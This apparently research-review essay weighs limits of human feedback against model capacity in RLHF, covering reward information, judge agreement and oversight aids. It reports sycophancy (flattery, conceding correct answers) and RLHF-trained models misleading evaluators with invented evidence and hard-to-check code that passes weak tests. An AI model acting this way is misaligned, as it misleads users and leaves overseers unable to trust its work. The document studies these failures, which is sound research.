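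The difference was 215 bits for supervised training and 113 for GRPO. One set of sums might have been easier than the other, so the researchers also trained control adapters on different sums and tested them on the same two sets. The controls had memorised neither set but still showed a difference of 22 bits for supervised training and 55 for GRPO. Subtracting these leaves about 193 bits for supervised training and 57 for GRPO.

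Both amounts are tiny compared with the capacity of the adapter, whose 2.2 million weights could store more than 4 million bits. The two amounts measure only what the adapters memorised about particular sums, not whatever they learned about addition in general. They show that GRPO can reach the same accuracy while memorising less, but the evidence comes from one small model and one simple task.

In a clearer test of what a right-or-wrong mark cannot convey, the researchers hid codes in the training data that the model could not have known or worked out. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of that in the eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none. For each two-digit code that appeared 64 times, the GRPO model made 1,536 guesses, and at most ten were right. It never guessed an eight-digit code correctly.

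A guess at one of these longer codes has about a one in 90 million chance of being right, so being told "wrong" supplies less than a millionth of a bit. If a judge instead compared two guesses and picked the closer one, each choice could rule out half the remaining numbers, and 27 well-chosen comparisons would find the code. Either kind of feedback could in principle carry a full bit. How much it carries depends on how uncertain the result is beforehand, which the people designing the feedback can control.

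### Ord's argument and the reply to it

Ord estimates from the one-bit limit that reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model can learn from every token, at about three bits per token. In reinforcement learning, it may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets its single bit, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. For an agent whose tasks take a million tokens, the figure falls to a millionth of a bit per token. Ord expects the gap to grow as developers train agents on longer tasks.

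To check the pretraining figure, he compares GPT-4's size with its training data. He estimates that it has about a trillion weights, which take up 30 trillion bits, and that it trained on 10 trillion tokens. That gives three bits of storage per token. But a weight holds less learned information than the 30 bits it occupies in a file. If large models hold two to four bits per weight, as measured in small ones, GPT-4 could have retained at most 0.2 to 0.4 bits per token. This shrinks the gap by a factor of about ten, but it is still very large.

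Reinforcement learning has nonetheless improved models quickly. In Akgül and colleagues' experiment, a thousand right-or-wrong marks, which carry at most a thousand bits in total, raised a model's average accuracy by 12 points. That should have been impossible if bits per token determined how fast a model improved.

The best reply is that a reward carries far less information than pretraining text, but all of it concerns success. A model in pretraining learns to predict every word of a recipe, a forum argument or a proof, and few of those words bear on whether it can solve a given problem. This difference in relevance would also explain why imitating the model's own successful attempts levelled off in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, even though imitation gives the model something to learn at every token. Ord anticipates part of this reply, noting that the exact wording of a hasty online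 comment is worth little to anyone.

The reply holds only if the model is already close to success. A few hundred bits can select a better way of using what the model learned in pretraining, but they could not teach it a language from scratch. The reply also assumes that the reward measures what people want. When judges reward flattery, their labels give an equally concentrated signal for it.

Ord accepts that reinforcement learning works but suggests that its gains are narrow. Earlier game-playing agents became superhuman at the games they trained on but gained little ability at others. He expects models trained mainly by reinforcement learning to improve in the areas that developers choose, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared as pretraining grew. The adapter experiments cannot test this because the models were both trained and tested on mathematics.

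### From automatic rewards to human labels

Most of these experiments used rewards from an answer key, so applying their results to human feedback requires some justification. The conclusion about storage should apply easily, because human labels are usually fewer than automatic marks and each carries less information. An adapter with room for 320,000 correct marks therefore also has room for everything relevant in 5,000 human comparisons.

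The rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B also has room to memorise labelling mistakes. Suppose 5,000 labels are each right 73% of the time, and the mistakes are random. Together the labels carry about 800 bits of information about the target, and memorising which ones are wrong would take about 4,200 more. The adapter could store more than a thousand times that amount, but an adapter with 208 bits could not store all the mistakes. Very small adapters might therefore filter out random errors, as some student models do in weak-to-strong training, though the 13-parameter experiments used automatic rewards and did not test this. Such adapters would probably still learn a shared bias, such as a preference for long answers, because it takes few bits to store.

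Reward models complicate the one-bit limit because they give each attempt a graded score. If the policy's training could distinguish 256 levels of advantage, each attempt might supply up to eight bits. But these bits are about the reward model, which learned what the judges want from their labels and its own pretraining. A policy that trains on a million such scores can receive millions of bits, and if people supplied only a few thousand labels, most of those bits must concern the reward model's quirks. This is consistent with overoptimisation.

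### Whether richer feedback helps

One easy way to get more information from a label is to ask how sure the judge is. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on half the comparisons and 51% of the time on the other half. Overall accuracy is 73%, so a choice with no confidence report carries 0.16 bits. If the judge also reports which half each comparison belongs to, the confident choices carry 0.71 bits and the others almost none, for an average of 0.36. The labels then carry more than twice as much information, even though the judge is no more accurate. This assumes that the judge knows when to be confident, since reporting high confidence in a wrong choice would make the error more persuasive.

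People can also write out their reasoning. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, work out how much this could be worth. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the steps between a question and its answer.) They compare the correct procedure $h_\star$ with a wrong one, $h$, and ask how often the two would look the same to someone who sees both the steps and the answer:

$$\mathcal I(h_\star,h)=-\ln P\big(\text{same steps and same answer}\big)$$

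Let $\mathcal I$ be the smallest of these values among all procedures whose answers are wrong more often than an acceptable rate $\varepsilon$. If there are $N$ possible procedures and the correct one is among them, the number of worked examples that is enough to rule out all the bad ones, with probability $1-\delta$, is

$$m=\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{\mathcal I}$$

With answers alone, the denominator is about $\varepsilon$.

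Suppose a developer must choose among 1,024 possible procedures and wants 95% confidence that the chosen one is wrong at most 1% of the time. This takes about 1,000 examples if they show only answers, because a bad procedure could still give the correct answer 99 times in 100. If the examples also show the steps, and every bad procedure takes different steps at least half the time, $\mathcal I$ is at least 0.69 and 15 examples are enough. Each worked example then replaces nearly 70 bare answers. Showing the steps adds nothing if they differ only when the answers do.

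Richer feedback can even make a model learn less. Altabaa and colleagues consider a model that can learn to give the right answers but cannot reproduce the steps it is shown. If training selects the procedure that matches steps and answers together, every procedure available to the model may fail equally, so the answers no longer help to choose between them. In that case, the model would have learned more from the answers alone. The value of richer supervision therefore depends on what the model can represent.

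Worked solutions have helped in practice. In Cai and colleagues' study, a teacher's solutions gave the models information that right-or-wrong marks could not provide on problems they rarely or never solved.

A short written correction may use people's time better than a comparison or a full demonstration. Wen and colleagues, for example, imagine a judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. If a developer considers 1,024 possible preferences, identifying this one would take at least ten comparisons, even if every label were correct and each pair of poems halved the possibilities. One sentence could convey the preference to a model that understands English. The developer could then have the model revise its poem and train it on the revision. The model would already have been likely to write most of the words in the revision, so the new information should mostly be in the changes.

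Written feedback still has to be correct. If a judge wrongly believes that an answer should mention the risk of arthritis, writing "mention the risk of arthritis" supplies far more bits than clicking on the answer that mentions it, and teaches the model the same mistake faster.

### What a rank sweep can show

A rank sweep compares adapters of several sizes trained on the same data. If a tiny adapter does as well as full training, the number of trainable weights was not the limit, though the frozen model may still have been. Storage and ability are separate, as Tan and colleagues show with an adapter on a network whose frozen weights were random. After they let training adjust the scale of the network's output, the adapter stored slightly more than the same adapter on a pretrained model, but training 13 more weights would not be expected to teach the random network school mathematics.

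*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* also shows the pretrained model's contribution. Larger Qwen models needed fewer trained weights to come within 5% of their best performance, and Llama models generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen models for the same score. The paper suggests Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems. If so, the tiny adapters were mostly bringing out skills the model already had.

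A sweep in which larger adapters do better is harder to interpret. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained five models of up to 1.5 billion weights with GRPO, limiting each run to 24 hours on one graphics processor. Rank-8 adapters brought little improvement. With rank-256 adapters, DeepScaleR improved from 28.9% to 40.0% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, while two models already trained heavily in mathematics or reasoning got worse on an easier benchmark during training.

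Khan and colleagues conclude that low-rank adapters lack the capacity for this kind of learning, but limited storage is unlikely to explain their results. Eight attempts at each of their 7,000 problems would supply about 56,000 right-or-wrong marks, while a rank-8 adapter across all the layers of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model has about 9 million weights. The runs were short, some with fewer than 300 updates, and rank-256 adapters changed the models' behaviour up to three times as much as rank-8 adapters. The small adapters may just have needed more steps or a higher learning rate. Full training would not fit in the processor's memory, so the study could not check whether any adapter matched it.

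A sweep over adapter sizes is most informative when the smallest adapter succeeds. If it fails, the researcher has to retune the learning rate, train for longer and try placing the adapter on other layers before concluding that it is too small. In reinforcement learning, counting bits helps the researcher judge beforehand whether size is likely to matter. If the adapter can store many times more information than the rewards can carry, any gain from a larger one probably has a cause other than the extra storage.

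## Which human errors more labels remove, and which need outside checks

Collecting more labels corrects a judge's mistake only if the other judges don't make the same one. Suppose each judge on a panel is wrong 27% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. The majority of an odd number $n$ of judges is then wrong with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,0.27^{k}\,0.73^{\,n-k}$$

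Now suppose the judges on a second panel share a misconception that makes them all wrong on 10% of questions. On the rest, each judge is wrong 19% of the time, independently of the others. Each judge is also wrong 27% of the time overall.

| Judges voting | Majority's error, independent mistakes | Majority's error, misconception shared on 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | 18% | 18% |
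| 5 | 13% | 14% |
| 25 | 0.7% | 10% |

Only the second panel has an error floor, which is 10%. With three judges per question, a common number, the two panels do equally well. Agreement rates would wrongly make the second panel look more reliable, because two of its judges agree 72% of the time, compared with 61% for two judges from the first.

### How often judges agree

In recent projects, people comparing two answers have agreed roughly 70% to 80% of the time. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. In *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data with AI, human annotators agreed on almost 80% of a sample of 300 prompts.

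People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. If each choice reflects a settled preference with some random error, 68% agreement means that a single choice matches that preference about 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The sample is small, but repeated labelling removes errors of this kind.

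Raw agreement is misleading when one label is much commoner than the rest, because judges would then often agree by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and chance alone would produce about 50%, so their $\kappa$ is 0.43. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether an answer was faithful to its sources. But they labelled 86% of the answers fully supported, and labels assigned at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time. Their $\kappa$ is therefore a little under 0.4, lower than the experts'.

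Better instructions can raise agreement. When *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) improved its instructions, the share of answers on which three experts agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%. Some of the earlier disagreement evidently came from the wording of the task. Higher agreement does not prove higher accuracy, because an instruction can also lead every judge into the same mistake.

The model in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* matched the experts' preferences 65.7% of the time. The paper treats the experts' 71.4% agreement with each other as a practical upper bound, and attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous cases, not limited model capacity. This doesn't follow, because a perfect model could match the experts more often than they match each other, as with the summarisation judges earlier. Here it would match them about 83% of the time if their mistakes are independent,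 so the paper's model could still have a good deal to learn.

### Comparing judges with the truth

Measuring how much of the judges' error is shared requires questions with known answers, not just agreement figures. For example, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave programming problems to ten students. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a model-written program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the truth, which the researchers established with a much larger set of tests.

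If the students' judgments were correlated only because each student tracked the truth, the correlation between two students would be 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The actual correlation is far higher, so they must have had something else in common, and their method is a likely candidate. In a pilot study they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and almost all the students would accept a program that handles simple inputs but fails on difficult ones.

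These two correlations are enough to estimate what a larger panel would achieve. If $\rho_T$ is a judge's correlation with the truth and $\rho_J$ the correlation between two judges, the average verdict of $n$ judges has a correlation with the truth of

$$\rho_n=\frac{\rho_T\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho_J}}$$

Five students would raise it from 0.49 to 0.58, and an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.62. The figures come from one small group working on difficult problems under time pressure, and students with an hour each might share fewer mistakes. For that group, though, more labels of the same kind would not have removed the remaining error.

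### Whether judges prefer flattery

The best-studied candidate for a shared error is a preference for answers that agree with the user. A model is sycophantic if it gives such answers when it should not. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found this behaviour in five AI assistants of the time (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user objected to its answer.

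"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether human labels might be responsible for sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference labels. GPT-4 described each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model predicted from these which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to choose truthful answers.

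Another of their experiments suggests that the labels were only part of the problem. They used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of many answers, then repeated this with a user's explicit request for truthful answers added to the reward model's input. The answers picked the second time were more truthful, so the same reward model, trained on the same labels, could favour truth more strongly than it ordinarily did.

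Agreeing with a user is an error only if the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used an AI grader to assess how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched the majority verdict of three researchers in 92% of 299 test cases. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer in three datasets, and how large the gap was when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

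| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Preferred answer was less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena's voters, who are ordinary users of the site, strongly favoured answers that endorsed an invalid claim of this kind. Community Alignment's annotators, recruited in five countries for a study of diverse values, slightly disfavoured such answers.

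The lean toward agreeable answers almost disappears in Community Alignment, even though that dataset consists of comparisons. This is a problem for the argument in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy because comparisons inevitably lose the difference between a better answer and a more agreeable one. More votes from the same Chatbot Arena users would probably not reduce the lean, but different judges or instructions might. The three datasets also differ in their questions and candidate answers, so the judges may not account for the whole difference, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on any of them.

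### How a slight lean becomes a habit

Training can turn a slight preference among judges into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a user says they have heard that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis. The starting model agrees half the time, and 55 judges in 100 prefer the answer that agrees. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing answer's score is 0.2 higher. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the trained policy agrees with the user 60% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, which lets the policy move further from the starting model, it agrees 88% of the time. More labels would only measure the judges' 55-to-45 preference more precisely.

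Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for a reward model with unlimited labels and unlimited capacity. When the policy stays close to the starting model, training increases agreement if agreeing answers have a higher average score than corrections. These averages depend on how decisively judges prefer one answer, as well as how often. If an agreeing answer beats each of nine possible corrections by 60 votes to 40 but loses to a tenth by 99 to 1, it wins 54% of the comparisons but scores below the corrections' average. Training would then reduce agreement, at least at first. Stronger optimisation can reverse the direction of change, because a few answers with very high scores come to dominate.

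They also tested public reward models for this bias. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

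Unlike the theorem, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels. A reward model can favour the user's wrong answer because the judges favoured it, or because the model cannot identify the right one. In the second case, a more capable reward model trained on the same labels might no longer favour the wrong answer.

Preference labels are not the only source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from pretraining to release, and found two sycophantic behaviours with different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims in the question, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger with a record of mistakes. When a user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the three base models that could be tested mostly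 kept their answers, while every version with later training gave way more often than its base model.

In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only on demonstrations gave way most, and preference training then reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the rate rose at every stage. Demonstrations are also part of the supervision signal, so the second behaviour is still evidence of a problem in what people supplied, though not in the judges' choices in particular. The tests used multiple-choice questions and models of 7 to 8 billion weights that answered without reasoning first, so the pattern may differ in newer systems.

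### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

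OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions late on 27 April, which reduced much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version gave more balanced answers, so GPT-4o's size and architecture did not make the flattery unavoidable.

The episode is weaker evidence about the cause, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data, and the rollback reversed everything at once. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It calls this an early assessment and published no test that removed only the thumbs data. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI put more of the blame on feedback, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

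The episode is better evidence of how shared errors escape notice. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and relied on the users' approval. A larger trial would have measured that approval more accurately, but OpenAI would probably still have released the update.

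### Training that raised approval but not correctness

Wen and colleagues designed their experiment to detect this kind of failure, using tasks with known answers. In the first task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights answered questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. They trained it with two reward models, one that had learned from people's verdicts on such arguments and another that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. In the second task, a model of the same size wrote programs. They rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated how the students checked programs.

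People then evaluated each model before and after training, without knowing which version they were judging. The 35 evaluators for the first task had three minutes per question and could consult the story.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
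| Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. Evaluators who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so they were not getting lazier. After training, the story model defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its incorrect programs often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote.

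A later critique casts serious doubt on the story results. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. Because the policy could not learn to answer correctly and the reward model could not identify correct answers, training could reward almost nothing except persuasiveness.

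The critics reran the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, gave both models the full story, and had a newer Llama model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell while its reward rose. The original researchers defended their design in a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that real judges don't have time to check long documents and that many developers also shorten their inputs.

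The critique reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. It also found shortened inputs in the programming task, but in about a third of the problems rather than most. The original numbers are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training misleads people. They do show what can happen when judges cannot see the information they need to tell a right answer from a wrong one. The rerun gave the missing text to both the policy and the reward model, so nobody knows how much either would have gained if only one had received it.

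### Giving judges more help

If the supervision signal is the limit, helping the judges should improve the model that learns from them, even if nothing else changes. The most extreme form of help is to replace their verdicts with correct ones, which Wen and colleagues did as a check on their training code. When they rewarded the model for actual correctness, it became more accurate and its remaining errors misled people far less often, so the weaker reward had been limiting the model.

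Outside such experiments, correct verdicts are rarely available, and researchers have tried to improve human ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique code. On naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than people paid to review the code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated flawless. But it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a judge to reject good code. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

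In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested debate, another form of help, on the QuALITY stories. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers before a judge who could not read the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any arguments. By the earlier formula, this raises the information in each label from 0.03 to 0.47 bits, or about sixteen times as much.

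The benefit of debate may depend on the debaters having access to text that the judge can't see. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) used language models as judges. Debate beat having the judge answer directly when only the debaters could see the text, but results were mixed on tasks without that advantage. Many questions that people judge badly also lack it, such as whether a proof is correct when the judge can see the whole proof but can't follow it.

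These figures all describe the judges. Better judging suggests that a model trained on the assisted labels would improve, but confirming this requires training one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) comes closer to such a test. It reports that human guidance brought AI annotators' labels closer to a human-verified set, and that reward models improved substantially on every benchmark when trained on verified data with clear annotation rules. But this curation changes which examples the model learns from as well as their labels, and the chess experiments with filtered labels showed that selection alone can matter a good deal.

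Critiques, debate and similar help for human judges may also work less well on a model trained against human judgement. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of these methods do not test them on subtle errors that look right. A critic that finds ordinary bugs could miss the ones that remain because judges kept approving them.

### Fields with an answer key and fields without one

Models have progressed rapidly in mathematics and programming, where verifiers can check much of the work. Human judgement may be what holds models back in other fields, but this comparison is weak evidence for that, because mathematics and programming have other advantages.

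Mathematics and programming differ from fields like law in more than the quality of their labels. A verifier lets developers generate training data in bulk, as with AlphaProof's hundred million proofs, while nobody could commission that many essays with expert comments. Because grading each extra answer automatically costs almost nothing, developers also have good reason to run more reinforcement learning on mathematics than on legal advice, and a field that has had less training can look like one with worse labels. Programming tools also sell well, so companies would probably have invested in them even if every program needed a human reviewer. Finally, progress is easier to see with an answer key because errors in the test labels are less likely to hide it.

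The boundary between the two kinds of field isn't sharp either. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*, experts agreed more about reports on law and regulation ($\kappa$ of 0.50) or science and technology (0.48) than about reports on daily life (0.37) or the arts (0.35). But 0.50 is only moderate agreement, so long reports weren't easy to judge even in fields with checkable facts.

A comparison within one field avoids most of these difficulties. Wen and colleagues' programming task had an easy reward and a full reward for the same problems, so differences between fields in commercial interest or pretraining could not explain why a model did better with one reward than with the other.

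### When the helper makes the same mistakes

An AI assistant can correct an error that people share only if it doesn't make the same error. It may make that error too, because language models learn from human writing, and often from much of the same text as one another. In *TaP*, AI annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with almost 80% for people. Agreement between people and AI annotators reached 90% in some pairings, which suggests the AI labels were fairly accurate. But high agreement can come from accuracy or from shared mistakes, as with the two panels at the start.

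Shared mistakes greatly reduce the value of a second opinion. If the errors of $n$ judges have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging their scores reduces the error's variance by as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues measured how much more language models' mistakes overlap than their accuracy alone would predict. AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. In weak-to-strong training, the stronger student models gained more when the weaker supervisor's knowledge differed from theirs. More capable models also tended to make more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, replacing human judges with increasingly capable AI ones would remove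 independent errors but leave a growing share of the rest.

An assistant's independence can therefore matter more than its accuracy. If the panel shares a misconception on 10% of questions, an assistant that is right 95% of the time but makes all its mistakes on those questions corrects only half of the shared errors. An assistant that is right just 80% of the time, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the panel's, corrects 80% of them. The second assistant will also raise many more false objections on the other questions, and it is useful only if the judges can check its objections.

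AI judges can also introduce a systematic error that no human judge had. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write marking instructions for each. The request did not mention agreement, yet the model's instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

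They then trained copies of a Llama model with 3 billion weights, using an AI judge that followed either these instructions or a version that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to show the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, and the others in 36.9%. This gap had grown from 0.3 percentage points at step 10, and it was in the same direction for all 20 values. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions. The gap is modest, and it was measured on a single small model with values that the researchers selected to produce it. But it was caused by a few sentences of text that a developer can read and rewrite, unlike a misconception among human judges.

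## How to design an experiment that separates the two causes

According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, current models often hand in sloppy or incomplete work that looks good, mostly on tasks that are larger, harder or difficult to check with a program. The difficulty of the tasks suggests that model capacity is the limit, while the difficulty of checking them suggests that the supervision signal is. Hard tasks also tend to be hard to check, so observing finished systems cannot separate the two explanations. An experiment can separate them by changing the model and the labels, first separately and then together.

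### Four models and an invented result

Suppose a researcher wants a reward model to pick the working program from a pair. Novice programmers (the crowd) and experienced engineers (the experts) label the same pairs. The researcher trains a small model and a large one on each set of labels, then scores all four on new pairs, using hidden tests to determine which program works. The scores in this table are invented.

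| | Crowd labels | Expert labels | Gain from better labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 70 | 72 | 2 |
| Large model | 74 | 88 | 14 |
| Gain from a larger model | 4 | 16 | |

The interaction is the difference between the two gains from better labels:

$$(88-74)-(72-70)=12$$

Expert labels add only 2 points on the small model, and the larger model adds only 4 with crowd labels, so a researcher who tested either change alone would conclude that it barely helped. Changing both adds 18 points. The labels therefore add 14 points if the model grows first, and the larger model adds 16 if the labels improve first. Averaging the two orders gives 8 points to the labels and 10 to the model, but no developer would see those gains in practice. These results don't identify a single bottleneck, so a developer can only ask which change would help most given the model and labels they already have.

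Whether an interaction appears can also depend on how the researcher measures improvement. If better labels cut one model's error rate from 40% to 20% and another's from 20% to 10%, the gains differ by 10 points, but both error rates fall by half. The researcher should choose the measure before seeing the results. In the invented example, the choice makes little difference because expert labels remove 7% of the small model's errors and 54% of the large model's.

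An interaction combines four scores, so chance affects it more than it affects a single score. With 1,000 separate test pairs for each model, chance would typically move the interaction by about 2.7 points. An interaction of 12 points is much larger than that, but one of 3 points could be due to chance. Testing all four models on the same pairs usually reduces this effect, and repeating each training run shows how much the results vary for reasons other than the choice of test pairs.

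### The full design

Four models can reveal an interaction but not what is wrong with the crowd's labels. A fuller version has six parts.

1. **Models.** Use five sizes from one family, all pretrained on the same text.
2. **Pairs.** Have both groups label the same pairs under the same instruction, to choose the program that works. If the engineers also reward readable code, their labels answer a different question from the hidden tests.
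3. **Label types.** Train on single crowd labels, the majority of five crowd labels, expert labels, and expert labels with enough random errors added to make them as inaccurate as single crowd labels.
4. **Label counts.** Use 1,000 labelled pairs and double the number five times, to 32,000. Each smaller set should be part of the next.
5. **Training.** Use one training method throughout, and try the same number of settings for every combination.
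6. **Score.** Run the hidden tests on new pairs. Nobody should use them to train a model or to choose its settings.

With three repeats, the experiment takes 360 training runs. People only have to label the pairs once, because every model size uses the same labels. The researcher could save computing power by training adapters, after checking that the adapter's size is not itself a limit.

The four label types separate noise from errors that the crowd shares. Suppose the large model scores 74 with single crowd labels, 78 with majority labels, 84 with corrupted expert labels and 88 with the original expert labels. Majority voting removes independent slips and adds 4 points, so noise accounts for about 4 of the 14 points between single crowd labels and original expert labels. The single crowd labels and the corrupted expert labels have the same error rate, but the model scores 10 points lower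 with the crowd labels. The other 10 points therefore come from the pattern of the crowd's errors.

Models given equal tuning effort may still need different settings, because the best learning rate for a small model may work badly for a large one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* compared two learning rates in pilot runs and used the better one for all the main runs because it won every time. If the best rate had varied between models, using a single rate would have put some at a disadvantage. The researcher should choose settings using held-out labels of the same type as the training labels, because gold labels would give the crowd-trained models information that the crowd did not supply.

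Comparing equal numbers of labels shows what causes the error, but a developer deciding how to spend a budget needs to compare sets of labels that cost the same. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) assumed that a high-quality label costs $1 and a weak label costs $0.10. They trained Llama-3 8B first on weak labels from a much smaller model and then on high-quality ones. On three sets of common-sense questions, the best way to spend $65 was to buy only weak labels. The best share of weak labels fell to 90% with a budget of about $257, 30% with about $1,025, and zero with about $4,097. Weak labels helped until the model had learned most of what it could from them, and after that, spending the money on high-quality labels helped more.

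The design trains only reward models, so only one model changes size. A study of the complete RLHF process would have to vary the policy's size separately from the reward model's. Otherwise, a larger policy could improve the answers, and researchers could wrongly conclude that a larger reward model had learned more from its labels.

### Fitting an error floor

With many model sizes and label counts, the researcher can estimate the error that would remain if both kept growing. For each label type, a common formula is

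$$\text{error}=\text{floor}+A\,N^{-a}+B\,D^{-b}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the model and $D$ is the number of labels. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as labels accumulate. $A$ and $B$ set how large these terms are, and $a$ and $b$ set how fast they shrink.

In an invented example, a model has an error of 34% with 1,000 labels, 27% with 4,000 and 23.5% with 16,000. The first fourfold increase removes 7 points and the second removes 3.5. If each further increase removes half as much as the last, together they will remove another 3.5 points, and the error will level off at 20%. The same calculation for models four and sixteen times as large gives levels of 16% and 14%. These levels follow the same pattern, falling by 4 points and then by 2, so they approach a floor of 12%.

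Real scores are not this tidy, so a computer searches for the floor and the four other values that bring the formula closest to all the scores. The search should start from many different guesses, because very different combinations of values can fit almost equally well. Repeating it on random subsets of the runs gives a range for the floor. A stricter check is to fit the formula without the largest model and the largest set of labels, then see whether it predicts the omitted scores.

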